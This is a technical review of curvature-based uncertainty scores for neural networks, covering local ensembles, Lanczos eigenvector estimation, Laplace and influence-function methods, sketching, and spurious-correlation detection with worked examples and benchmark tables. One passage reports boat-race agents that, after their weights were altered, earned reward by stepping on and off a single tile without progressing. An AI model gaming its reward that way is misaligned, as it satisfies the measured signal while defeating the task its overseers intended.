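The steep eigenvector is $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 4, and the flat one is $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0. Moving along the flat one raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, which keeps their sum at 1. The prediction on an input $(a, b)$ is $w_1a + w_2b$, so its gradient is just $(a, b)$. With $m = 1$, the score is

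$$\mathcal{E}_1(a, b) = \frac{|a - b|}{\sqrt2}.$$

Like the spread between training runs, the score is proportional to $|a - b|$. It is 0 on (1, 1) and (3, 3), and $\sqrt2$ on the conflict input (1, −1).

Retraining does not reveal the ambiguity if both weights start at zero, or if training includes a small penalty on large weights. The score stays the same in both cases because it depends on which weights would fit the data, not on which of them training reaches.

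In the example, the gradients on the two training inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the score is zero for exactly those inputs whose gradient is a multiple of (1, 1). *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) proves a general version of this for linearised networks. The proof uses the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the terms that contain the network's second derivatives. Steps along this matrix's directions of zero curvature leave every training prediction unchanged, but they change the prediction on a new input if its gradient is not a linear combination of the training gradients. Predictions on OOD inputs that meet this condition therefore vary more than predictions on training inputs. However, ordinary test inputs can meet it too, so only experiments can show whether OOD inputs score higher than ordinary ones.

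### Finding the steep directions

The largest network in the experiments of Madras and colleagues had 1.37 million weights. Its Hessian $H$ has about 1.9 trillion entries, which would need 7.5 terabytes of storage at four bytes each. The Lanczos iteration estimates the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues without storing the matrix. It only needs a way to compute the product $Hv$ for any vector $v$.

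This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient of the loss changes as the weights move in the direction $v$:

$$Hv = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{\nabla L(\theta^* + hv) - \nabla L(\theta^*)}{h}.$$

In the two-feature example, both entries of the loss gradient equal $2(w_1 + w_2 - 1)$. Raising $w_1$ by $h$ adds $2h$ to each entry, so $H$ times (1, 0) is (2, 2). Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute such products exactly and efficiently, and standard machine learning software can now do this automatically.

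The Lanczos iteration starts with a random vector of length 1. At each step, it multiplies the latest vector by the Hessian, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier vectors, and rescales the result to length 1. Multiplication by the Hessian stretches each component in proportion to its eigenvalue, so steep directions soon dominate. The vector (2, 2) above is already parallel to the steep eigenvector after one multiplication. After $k$ steps, the collected vectors form a matrix $V$ with $k$ columns. The small $k \times k$ matrix $V^\top H V$ has non-zero entries only on its main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it. Standard routines quickly find its eigenvectors, and multiplying these by $V$ gives estimates of the steepest eigenvectors of $H$.

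In exact arithmetic, subtracting the parts along the last two vectors would be enough, and the computer would only have to hold three vectors at a time. Rounding errors make this shortcut unreliable. In *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024) ran 40 steps of the three-vector version on a digit classifier with 44,000 weights, and several of the resulting vectors were copies of the same eigenvector. Madras and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the parts along all earlier vectors, twice at each step. Their code is about 20 lines long, but it has to keep every vector in memory.

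The method's main drawback is the memory it uses. For the network with 1.37 million weights, Madras and colleagues computed 3,000 vectors, which contain 4.1 billion numbers and take up about 16 gigabytes. A deep ensemble of ten such networks would need only 55 megabytes. Local ensembles therefore save training time but need much more storage. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg later reduced the storage needed by compressing the vectors.

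The time required is more modest. A developer computes the vectors only once, and each test input then takes one gradient and $m$ dot products. To speed up the Lanczos iteration, Madras and colleagues estimated each Hessian-vector product from a few small batches of training data, such as five batches of 32 examples. This makes the eigenvector estimates noisier.

### Choosing how many directions to remove

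The best $m$ is the smallest one for which all the remaining directions are flat. The two-feature example shows what happens on either side of it:

| Directions removed | Score on (1, 1) | Score on (3, 3) | Score on (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $m = 0$ | 1.41 | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| $m = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| $m = 2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $m$ is too small, the score includes directions that the data constrain, so it is high even for inputs whose predictions the data determine. With $m = 0$, the score is the length of the gradient, and the harmless input (3, 3) gets the highest score. If $m$ is too large, the score excludes some flat directions and misses real ambiguity.

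In a real network, the eigenvalues usually shrink gradually, so no obvious gap separates steep directions from flat ones. Trying different values of $m$ takes little extra computation, because the eigenvectors for a large $m$ include those for every smaller one. But picking the value that best detects OOD inputs requires examples of such inputs, which a developer may not have. Madras and colleagues left a general rule for choosing $m$ to future work. Their choices ranged from 10 to 3,000, partly because of memory limits, and they note that a larger $m$ would have improved some results.

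### Laplace approximation and influence functions

Two older families of methods also combine the Hessian with the prediction gradient, but they weight the directions differently. The Laplace approximation interprets the training loss as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution over weights, up to a constant, and replaces this distribution with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*$. The covariance of the Gaussian is $H^{-1}$, so the variance of the linearised prediction is

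$$g^\top H^{-1} g = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \frac{(\xi_j^\top g)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each direction has the weight $1/\lambda_j$. In a local ensemble, steep directions have weight 0 and flat ones have weight 1.

Dividing by the eigenvalue is reasonable when the data constrain every direction, but unreliable when some eigenvalues are close to zero. Eigenvalues of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$ both describe directions that the data barely constrain, but the Laplace formula gives the second direction a hundred times the weight of the first, and the difference may be mostly numerical error. In the two-feature example, one eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

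The usual fix, damping, adds a constant $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the variance in the two-feature example is $2/4.01$, or about 0.5, on (1, 1) and $2/0.01 = 200$ on (1, −1). The damped variance therefore flags the conflict input, as the local ensemble does.

This agreement extends beyond the example. Miani, Roy and Hauberg prove that the damped Laplace covariance differs from a scaled covariance over the flat directions by at most $1/(\tau + \alpha)$, where $\tau$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the example, this bound is about 0.25, while the variance along the flat direction is $1/\alpha = 100$. The undamped Laplace formula does break down when predictions are underdetermined, as Madras and colleagues write of Laplace approximations in general, but their claim is too strong for the damped formula. A doctoral thesis from the Technical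 University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), derives a Gaussian over the flat directions as an exact Bayesian posterior, though under assumptions that its author calls arguably extreme.

Methods based on influence functions estimate how the trained weights would change if the training data changed. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, use them to imitate the bootstrap without retraining, in a method called resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE). If training example $i$ appears $c_i$ times in a bootstrap sample, the new weights are approximately

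$$\theta' \approx \theta^* - H^{-1} \sum_i (c_i - 1)\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The RUE score is the spread of the predictions over many such samples. (Madras and colleagues' formula for the influence function contains another slip, since it equates a vector with its own squared length.)

RUE also divides by the eigenvalues and needs damping, but in the two-feature example it fails in the opposite way from the undamped Laplace approximation. Every training gradient is parallel to (1, 1), so no choice of counts $c_i$ can change the difference between the two weights. Damped RUE therefore gives a score of exactly 0 on (1, −1), the input whose prediction the training data do not determine. Adding noise to the labels or retraining on real bootstrap samples from the same starting weights would not help, because no training example separates the two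 features.

RUE measures how much a prediction would change if the model were trained on another sample from the same source. This is useful for finding errors on familiar kinds of input. Schulam and Saria tested how well it detected predictions with large errors on eight small regression datasets. RUE did better than the Laplace approximation on most datasets and for most error thresholds, although every method had an AUROC below 0.56 on data from a power plant.

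### Tests on tabular data

Madras and colleagues first tested whether their score predicts how much predictions vary across retrained networks. On each of four small tabular datasets, they trained 20 networks that differed only in the random seed. For every test input, they compared the standard deviation of the 20 predictions with the average of the 20 networks' local-ensemble scores. The correlation was 0.76 for Boston house prices, 0.50 for diabetes progression, 0.76 for the age of abalone and 0.87 for wine quality. They attribute the weak correlation for diabetes to noisier data, since the networks' predictions varied about ten times as much there as on the other datasets.

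A correlation of 0.87 means that the score accounts for about three quarters of the variation in spread, while 0.50 means about one quarter. These figures may also overstate how well the method works in practice, because someone who uses local ensembles to avoid retraining has only one network's score, which is probably noisier than an average over 20.

The next experiment recreated the structure of the two-feature example in the same four datasets. Madras and colleagues picked two existing features at random and added a new one that was a weighted average of them:

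$$\tilde x = \beta x_i + (1 - \beta) x_j.$$

The network can then fit the training data equally well using the new feature or the original pair. At test time, some inputs received a value of $\tilde x$ drawn independently of the other two features, so only the combination of values was new, as with a conflict input.

The flat direction can be constructed in any unit of the network's first layer by adding $\beta c$ to the weight on $x_i$, adding $(1 - \beta)c$ to the weight on $x_j$, and subtracting $c$ from the weight on $\tilde x$. These changes cancel on the training data, where $\tilde x = \beta x_i + (1 - \beta)x_j$. If $\tilde x$ differs from that value by $d$, they change the unit's weighted sum by $-cd$, which can affect the prediction.

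The score separated altered inputs from unaltered ones better than three baselines. Each baseline measured the distance from a test input to its nearest neighbour among ordinary validation inputs, using the raw features, all of the network's internal activations, or only those of the last hidden layer. On the wine data, local ensembles outperformed all three for every number of added features. The method still worked fairly well when Madras and colleagues made the flat direction slightly steep by adding noise to the new features. Results on the other datasets were similar.

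This is good evidence that the score detects broken correlations that distance misses, at least when the correlation is linear and the networks are small. However, the comparison did not include retrained networks, so it doesn't show how much detection performance is lost by estimating sensitivity from one network. Results were mixed in a separate test on photographs of faces with a planted spurious correlate.

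### Replacing the prediction gradient with the loss gradient

In some experiments, Madras and colleagues used the gradient of the loss on the test input instead of the gradient of the prediction. The loss depends on the true label, which nobody knows at test time, so they computed a score for each possible label and kept the lowest.

This changes what the score measures. For a network with one output $\hat y$, the chain rule gives

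$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\, \nabla_\theta \hat y,$$

so the new score is the old one multiplied by $|\partial \ell / \partial \hat y|$. This factor is small when the prediction is close to one of the possible labels. The loss-gradient score therefore mixes sensitivity with the network's confidence. A very confident prediction can get a low score even if it varies a lot across the local ensemble.

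The simplest experiment with this version used points scattered around the curve $y = \sin 4x$. The training points had $x$ between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, and the test points ranged from −3 to 4. Twenty tiny networks, each with two hidden layers of three units, disagreed most for $x$ below −1 and above 2. They agreed more between 0 and 1, which also had no training points, so that gap is harder to detect from their disagreement.

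For one of these networks, removing two eigenvectors gave an AUROC above 0.9 for detecting test points outside the training ranges. Removing ten worked best, and removing more made the results worse. The network has 22 weights, including biases, so ten eigenvectors span almost half the dimensions of its weight space.

Detection improved even when some eigenvector estimates were poor. Madras and colleagues suggest that the errors do little harm because errors in a high-dimensional space are mostly perpendicular to a small flat subspace. That explanation is doubtful for a 22-dimensional space. It is also unlikely to apply to large networks, where most directions are flat, so a poor estimate of a steep eigenvector would mostly remove flat directions and leave the steep one in place.

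Madras and colleagues also used the loss-gradient score to choose training examples, the task for which query by committee was invented. They tested it on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST), starting with two labelled images from each of ten classes. In each round, they drew 500 unlabelled images, labelled the ten with the highest scores and retrained the network. The error rate fell faster than with randomly chosen images, and the advantage grew in later rounds. Ten eigenvectors were enough, which fits the observation that classifiers have about as many steep directions as classes.

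Random choice is a weak baseline, though. A common alternative is to label the images on which the network is least confident. The loss-gradient score depends partly on confidence, so confidence could account for some or all of the gain. A comparison with confidence-based selection would have shown how much the flat directions contribute.

### Recognising phases of matter

Physicists use neural networks to recognise phases of matter, but they often have no independent way to check the answers in an unexplored part of a phase diagram. Dawid and colleagues tested local ensembles on a system whose phases are known, a version of the Fermi-Hubbard model with 12 sites in a row. Particles hop between sites with strength $J$ and repel their neighbours with strength $V$. They spread evenly along the row when the repulsion is weak and settle on every other site when it is strong. The network takes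 a quantum state, written as 924 numbers, and outputs the phase.

The network had only 720 weights, so Dawid and colleagues could compute the whole Hessian (518,400 entries) without the Lanczos iteration. They chose $m$ by increasing it until the scores of all test inputs began to level off, which happened at $m = 12$. This rule requires no OOD examples.

They created OOD inputs by randomly shuffling the 924 numbers in some of the test states. Every shuffled state had a clearly higher score than the ordinary states with similar values of $V/J$. They compared this score with the test loss, calculated as if the predicted label were correct, which is high when the network is unsure. The loss failed to identify some of the shuffled states where $V/J$ was between 0.75 and 2. At $V/J = 2$, the network was more confident about the shuffled state than about its ordinary neighbours.

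Since Dawid and colleagues used the loss gradient, confidence also affects their score. But the score detected states that the loss did not, which suggests that the flat directions also contribute. The test was fairly easy because shuffling destroys all the structure in a state. The score also rose for ordinary states near the boundary between the phases. A shuffled state can score higher than its neighbours but lower than an ordinary state elsewhere, so a single threshold might not work as well as comparing each state with its neighbours. The paper reports no AUROC that would settle this.

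Dawid and colleagues used RUE for a different purpose, to put error bars on the predictions. The error bars were widest for misclassified states near the phase boundary. As in the two-feature example, RUE responds to scarce or confusing training data, while local ensembles respond to directions that the data do not constrain.

### One basin, small steps and small networks

A local ensemble covers only one basin of the loss, the region around a single minimum. Separate training runs can end in different basins, where the networks may rely on different features. Suppose the loss in the two-feature example includes an extra penalty, $10\,w_1^2w_2^2$, which discourages using both features at once. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) still have zero loss and still give opposite answers on (1, −1), but the loss rises between them. At (1, 0), the eigenvalues of the Hessian are now about 22.2 and 1.8,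 so the local ensemble has no flat direction along which to vary the weights. Retraining from several seeds could still reach both solutions and reveal the disagreement. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their method does not fully replace a trained ensemble. A low score is only weak evidence that the training data determine a prediction, though a high score is evidence that they don't.

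The linear approximation also limits the score, which describes only very small changes to the weights, whereas retraining can move them a long way. A neural network's prediction is nonlinear in its weights, and a direction that is flat at $\theta^*$ may become steep a short distance away.

The score also depends on which weights the network uses to represent a function. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not affect any prediction. But it changes the gradients and the Hessian, so it can change the scores and the ranking of inputs by score.

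The original experiments used small networks. Those for the wine data had roughly 2,500 weights, and the Lanczos iteration ran for up to 2,000 steps, enough to remove most of the directions. Removing most of the directions is impossible for large models, because with 10 billion weights, just 100 Lanczos vectors would take up 4 terabytes.

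## Curvature-based scores for larger networks

Memory limits how many eigenvectors the local-ensemble score can use, because $k$ eigenvectors of a network with $p$ weights contain $kp$ numbers. For an image classifier with 200 million weights, a hundred eigenvectors take up about 80 gigabytes, the entire memory of a large GPU. A developer with spare memory for only three copies of the network can remove only three steep directions, but even a classifier with ten classes has about nine steep directions.

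Newer methods compress the eigenvectors or simplify the curvature matrix, which makes the score practical to compute for larger networks. However, they still rely on the curvature at a single point in weight space.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Most of these methods replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on training input $i$ with respect to the weights, and let $C_i$ contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. Then

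$$G = \sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i, \qquad H = G + \sum_i \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_c}\, \nabla^2 f_c(x_i),$$

where $f_c$ is the network's output number $c$. The extra term in the Hessian comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves. It vanishes for a model that is linear in its weights, such as the two-feature example, and it shrinks as the network fits its training data better.

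Without that term, the matrix has no negative eigenvalues under the usual losses, so the flat directions are those with the smallest eigenvalues. Miani and colleagues computed local-ensemble scores with both matrices and found that the choice made little practical difference. In their main results, the two AUROCs never differed by more than 0.03.

### Compressing the eigenvectors

Miani and colleagues introduced the Sketched Lanczos Uncertainty score, a compressed version of the local-ensemble score. It uses sketching, which multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to get one with far fewer entries, while approximately preserving lengths and dot products.

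Their sketch flips the signs of randomly chosen entries, applies a Fourier transform, keeps $s$ random entries of the result and rescales them. The sign flips and the transform spread the vector's length almost evenly over all the entries, so a random sample of entries is enough to estimate the whole length. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the low-memory Lanczos iteration on $G$, keeping only the last three full-length vectors.
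2. Sketch each new vector down to $s$ numbers, and store only the sketch.
3. After $k$ steps, make the $k$ short vectors perpendicular to one another and give each a length of 1.
4. For a test input, sketch the prediction gradient and measure how much of it lies along the short vectors.

The score is the squared length of the full gradient minus the squared length of the steep part:

$$\mathrm{SLU}(x) = \lVert J(x) \rVert^2 - \lVert U_S^\top S J(x)^\top \rVert^2.$$

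Here $S$ is the sketching matrix and the columns of $U_S$ are the short vectors. This is the square of the local-ensemble score, apart from the sketching error and the change of matrix.

The method sketches the vectors before making them perpendicular, because the more natural opposite order requires all $k$ full-length vectors in memory at once. Miani and colleagues prove that sketching first changes the result only slightly. It also makes the duplicate eigenvectors of the low-memory iteration mostly harmless, because the score depends only on the subspace that the vectors span. In the digit classifier with 44,000 weights, the low-memory and high-memory versions found nearly the same ten leading directions, and their projections differed by 0.03 out of a maximum of 1.

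The sketch size needed for a given accuracy grows only with $\log p$. Going from 200 million weights to 2 billion would require a sketch about 12% longer. Total memory grows faster, because the method also stores about $4p$ numbers while it runs and $p$ at test time. Miani and colleagues compressed 30 eigenvectors for the largest network they tested from 24 gigabytes to 2.4.

The theoretical guarantee bounds the error by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the squared gradient length, not of the score, so the permitted error can be large even when the score is small. In the two-feature example (which is too small to need sketching), the harmless input (3, 3) has a squared gradient length of 18 and a true score of 0. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 would allow an error of 1.8, almost as large as the squared score of 2 on the conflict input.

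For a network with $t$ outputs, the rule of thumb is $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{kt/s}$. With fixed memory, doubling the number of eigenvectors halves the sketch size and so doubles the error. In the FashionMNIST experiment, $k = 132$, $t = 10$ and $s = 1{,}000$, so $\varepsilon \approx 1.15$. An error that large makes the guarantee uninformative, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

### Results with the memory of three networks

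Miani and colleagues gave each method roughly enough memory for three copies of the weights. That allows three eigenvectors for an ordinary local ensemble, three networks for a deep ensemble, and between 30 and 132 compressed eigenvectors for the sketched score. The budget excludes the random signs used for sketching, which need little memory if stored as single bits. The table gives AUROCs for detecting OOD inputs. It also includes diagonal Laplace, a Laplace approximation that treats each weight separately and needs only one number per weight.

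| Training data and network size | OOD inputs | Sketched Lanczos | Local ensemble | Diagonal Laplace | Deep ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 16,000 weights | FashionMNIST | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| FashionMNIST, 44,000 weights | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
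| FashionMNIST | Rotated clothing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, 272,000 weights | House numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CelebA faces, 3.9 million weights | Food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CelebA faces | Faces with glasses, moustaches or beards | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

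Compression helped most when a network trained on FashionMNIST was used to detect MNIST digits, raising the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.94. This advantage is partly due to the tight memory budget. With enough memory to store ten networks, the ordinary local ensemble rose to 0.88 and the sketched score only to 0.95, while an ensemble of ten networks reached 0.99.

With the roles reversed, the sketched score failed badly, with an AUROC of 0.26. Increasing the number of eigenvectors from 45 to 150 raised it only to 0.28, so the memory limit was not the main problem.

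One possible reason is that many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction. Diagonal Laplace gives these weights a very large influence, and some of these pixels are not black in images of clothing. The local-ensemble score gives the same influence to every direction it does not remove. The data partly constrain thousands of these directions, and ordinary digits may have large gradients along them.

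Diagonal Laplace can detect a feature that never appeared in training, but in the two-feature example it cannot detect a new combination of familiar features. It keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, where both entries are 2, so its variance on $(a, b)$ is $(a^2 + b^2)/(2 + \alpha)$, which is the same for (1, 1) and (1, −1). The flat direction requires both weights to move together, and an approximation that treats weights separately cannot represent it.

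On CIFAR-10, every method in the table was close to chance at detecting CIFAR-100 images and corrupted images. The corruption figures somewhat overstate performance because they omit five of the 19 corruption types, on which no method reached 0.5. The deep ensemble did surprisingly badly on house numbers, and an ensemble of ten did no better (0.45). Miani and colleagues define uncertainty as the variance of the networks' outputs. A measure based on predicted probabilities, such as mutual information, might have given a different result.

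The largest test used a Swin transformer with 197 million weights, trained on ImageNet without ten of its classes. On the eight excluded classes reported, the sketched score's AUROC ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes and averaged 0.62. It beat the ordinary local ensemble, which averaged 0.58, on seven of the eight. Miani and colleagues omitted the other two classes, carbonara and menus, because no method reached 0.5 on them. Including them would bring the sketched score's average below 0.60. They trained only one network of this kind, so they give no estimate of how much these figures vary between runs.

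The benchmark does not include the network's own confidence as a baseline, because the CelebA task predicts several attributes at once and so has no single confidence value. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the sketched score improves on confidence, which takes the least compute of any detector for ordinary classifiers.

### Cheaper approximations and retrained networks

Other recent methods avoid storing eigenvectors by simplifying the curvature matrix. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) ignore interactions between layers and approximate each layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. They use this approximation to calculate two variances for each prediction. One assumes that label noise is equally strong everywhere, and the other allows for more noise where the network makes larger training errors.

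They checked both against retraining on a toy problem, predicting $\sin(x)/x$. To test the second variance, they trained 100 networks on newly drawn datasets and compared it with the spread of the networks' predictions. To test the first, they used networks trained on the same inputs with new noise in the labels. The second variance matched its retrained networks well in all three tests. The first matched when the noise was uniform, but it underestimated the spread where labels were noisier than average. Where training inputs were rare, it missed much of the variation that new datasets produced.

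On CIFAR-10, Nodet and George compared the scores with a deep ensemble of ten networks at detecting misclassified images:

| Method | ResNet | Vision transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Second variance, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Second variance, last layer only | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The single-network scores took minutes to compute, while training the transformer ensemble took hours. At finding errors on familiar images, the scores are slightly less accurate than an ensemble for the ResNet and moderately less accurate for the transformer. Even with equal AUROCs, the two methods might flag different images.

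These scores also measure a different kind of sensitivity. Both have the form

$$v(x) = g^\top (F + \lambda I)^{-1} M (F + \lambda I)^{-1} g,$$

where $F$ and $M$ are both weighted sums of products of training gradients. Like RUE, they estimate how the prediction would change with new data from the same source, so they are exactly 0 on the conflict input in the two-feature example.

Curvature-based scores can still respond to inputs that the training data did not cover. Nodet and George grouped the MNIST digits into two artificial classes and left one digit out of training. The first variance detected the missing digit with an average AUROC of 0.80. The same test on FashionMNIST gave 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over five runs.

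Another shortcut is to consider only some of the weights. The usual choice is the last layer, but Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, pick a random subset from all layers. They tested this on diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. In a toy problem with nine clusters of points, their score was high for generated points that fell between clusters, while the last-layer version gave many of them low scores.

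A random subset of the weights can miss flat directions too. If it contains only one of the two weights in the two-feature example, the score is again the same on (1, 1) and (1, −1). In a large network, a subset may contain many weights that can compensate for one another, so this problem is probably less severe.

Sketching the gradients before inverting the curvature matrix causes a related problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that an extra error, which they call leakage, appears when a test gradient has a component along directions of zero curvature. A local ensemble measures exactly that component. Sketched Lanczos avoids inverting a sketched matrix by running the Lanczos iteration at full size and compressing only the results.

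Some methods sample alternative networks, which the sketched score cannot do, instead of calculating a score directly. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani and colleagues) projects random weight changes onto the flat directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix without storing its eigenvectors. This worked for vision transformers with up to 28 million weights. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) instead runs gradient descent on linearised copies of a trained network to imitate a deep ensemble. They report results as good as those of the best existing methods, often with a fraction of the computation.

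Some related scores don't estimate the spread of a prediction across networks. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes a score for generative models that uses the gradient of an input's likelihood, with each direction rescaled according to its curvature. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) alters a network's internal features instead of its weights. It trains a small added module to change the features as much as possible while keeping predictions on the training data the same. A new input gets a high score if the module changes the network's prediction on it.

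### How far the quadratic approximation holds

All the curvature scores describe the loss by its second derivatives at the trained weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead measured how far the weights can move in random directions before the network's predictions change by a fixed amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same.

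If the change in predictions were exactly quadratic, this region would be an ellipsoid whose width along each eigenvector is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$. Stretching the random directions by these factors would then give the exact volume from a single sample. The method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so larger estimates are better.

On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, stretching by only the Hessian's diagonal gave much better estimates than stretching by the full Hessian, which was hardly better than not stretching. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may be slightly misaligned with the directions in which the region extends furthest. The result comes from one small network, but it is a reason to doubt that the flattest eigenvectors identify the directions in which the weights can move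 far.

Other results in the same paper fit the quadratic approximation. In a quadratic bowl, the distance to the boundary grows with the square root of the allowed change, so the volume grows as that change to the power $p/2$. Scherlis and Belrose observed roughly this growth for Pythia 31M, a small language model, and for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. But the distance along a random direction depends on the average curvature, and a few steep directions dominate that average. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the approximation holds in the steep directions, but much weaker evidence that it holds in the flat ones.

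For local ensembles, the curvature is therefore probably adequate for finding the directions to remove, but it is less reliable for predicting the effect of moving the weights far along the remaining directions.

### Following the flat directions

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, move the weights a long way in many small steps. They start from a trained network and try to keep its outputs unchanged on a fixed set of inputs, called the probe set. The method repeats three operations:

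1. Take a small step along the flat directions.
2. Run a few steps of gradient descent to bring the outputs on the probe set back to their original values.
3. Recompute the curvature at the new weights, either on a schedule or when the outputs have drifted too far.

Each step can go in a random direction, or the researcher can steer it towards a goal, such as making the network's internal representations as different as possible from the original ones. Hessian Null Space Continuation explores solutions by producing alternative networks. It does not score inputs, so it is not a test-time detector. Each step also took about a minute for a vision transformer with 22 million weights.

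The method's design reflects several weaknesses of the one-point approximation. Huang and colleagues examined recurrent networks with 4,611 weights, trained to remember three binary values. Recomputing the curvature made little difference when the steps were small, but with large steps the loss grew out of control unless they recomputed the curvature often.

Even small steps raised the training loss, because training had stopped before the slope reached zero. Along the worst flat direction, the remaining slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to the change in loss as the curvature did. After 300 steps, the loss was about ten times its original value. Keeping the outputs fixed avoids this problem, since the difference from the original outputs has a slope of exactly zero at the start.

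The eigenvalues declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, so the number of directions counted as flat depended heavily on the cut-off. The eigenvalue was below one ten-millionth of the largest in 37% of directions, and below one hundredth of the largest in 99%.

Networks with similar weights and outputs can have very different internal representations. Huang and colleagues steered the vision transformer away from its original representations while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. By a standard measure of similarity, the representations of all seven other trained models in the comparison, and even those of an untrained transformer, were closer to the original ones than the new ones were.

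How much the predictions can differ depends on what the method holds fixed. In a separate test on 512 labelled ImageNet images, fixing all the outputs preserved 99.3% of the network's predictions on those images, even after a large change in representations. Fixing only the average loss preserved 79.3%. Networks with the same average loss can therefore disagree on about a fifth of the inputs used to calculate it. A local ensemble also constrains only an average loss, although over a much larger set of examples.

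Results outside the training distribution differed by task. When Huang and colleagues tested the altered transformers on drawings and sketches of ImageNet classes, the transformers still made errors on largely the same images as the original. Error consistency was near 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The original generally agreed less with networks that repeated its final training stage with a new seed. Large differences in internal representation therefore don't necessarily make a prediction sensitive.

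The recurrent networks varied more. All were at least 99% accurate on familiar inputs, but some lost accuracy sooner than the original when the input signals became weaker, stronger or rarer.

The clearest change in behaviour occurred in a simulated boat race, where an agent is meant to travel around a track. The reward counts each time the agent enters certain tiles in the right direction, so the agent can also earn points by stepping on and off a single tile. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on their actual progress, and all ten learned to follow the track. They then changed the weights to make the agents act as differently as possible while earning about the same reward. Three of the ten then stepped on and off one tile and made no progress around the track.

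## Detecting inputs where a spurious correlation breaks

If equally good training runs rely on different features, they should disagree on conflict inputs. How often they disagree depends on how evenly the runs are split between the features. In the two-feature example, if a share $r$ of the runs relies on the scanner mark and the rest on the tumour's shape, two random runs disagree on the conflict input with probability $2r(1-r)$. This is 50% for an even split, 18% if nine runs in ten rely on the mark, and 2% if 99 in 100 do.

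So detection works only if the data allow either feature and different runs learn to use different ones. The runs may all use the same feature, because networks often use whichever is easier to learn.

### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a spurious correlation" can mean three different tasks:

- Flagging a conflict input at test time. The detector receives a new input without its label and has to judge whether the model's answer depends on the correlate.
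- Finding the training examples that go against the correlation, such as a few malignant scans that happen to lack the mark. The developer has the labels here, so the detector can also use the model's mistakes.
- Naming the spurious correlate, for example by telling the developer that the model relies on the scanner mark.

A method for one of these tasks may be useless for another. If the correlation is perfect in the training data, there are no exceptions to find there, but conflict inputs can still appear later. A detector may also flag the right inputs without indicating which feature caused the problem. Most published work concerns training examples, because a developer can improve the model by retraining with more weight on the exceptions.

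### Faces with glasses and hats

Madras and colleagues tested whether the local-ensemble score could flag test inputs where a spurious correlation breaks. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, each annotated with 40 yes-or-no attributes. One attribute served as the label (Male or Attractive) and another as the spurious correlate (Eyeglasses or Wearing Hat). The training set included only photographs in which the two attributes had the same value. For Male and Eyeglasses, this left men with glasses and women without, so a network could classify every training image by the presence of glasses alone.

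Madras and colleagues chose these two labels because they are hard to predict and don't depend on one small area of the image. The four networks had error rates of 1% to 6% on held-out photographs that followed the correlation, and 90% to 98% on conflict images. Because there were only two possible answers, every error on a conflict image was the answer that fit the correlation, so the networks followed the glasses or the hat at least 90% of the time.

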